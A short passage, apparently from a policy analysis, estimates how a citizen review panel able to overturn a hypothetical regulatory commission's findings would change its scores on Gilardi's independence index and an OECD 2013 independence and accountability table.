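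If such a panel could overturn the invented commission's findings, the commission's score on Gilardi's index would fall by about 0.02, and its independence score on the OECD's 2013 table would worsen by 0.33 points. Its accountability score on the OECD table would stay the same if a court still heard the final appeal, but would also worsen by 0.33 points if the panel's decision were final. Yet ministers would have no more power over the commission than before, and people outside government and industry would have a way to make it reconsider.
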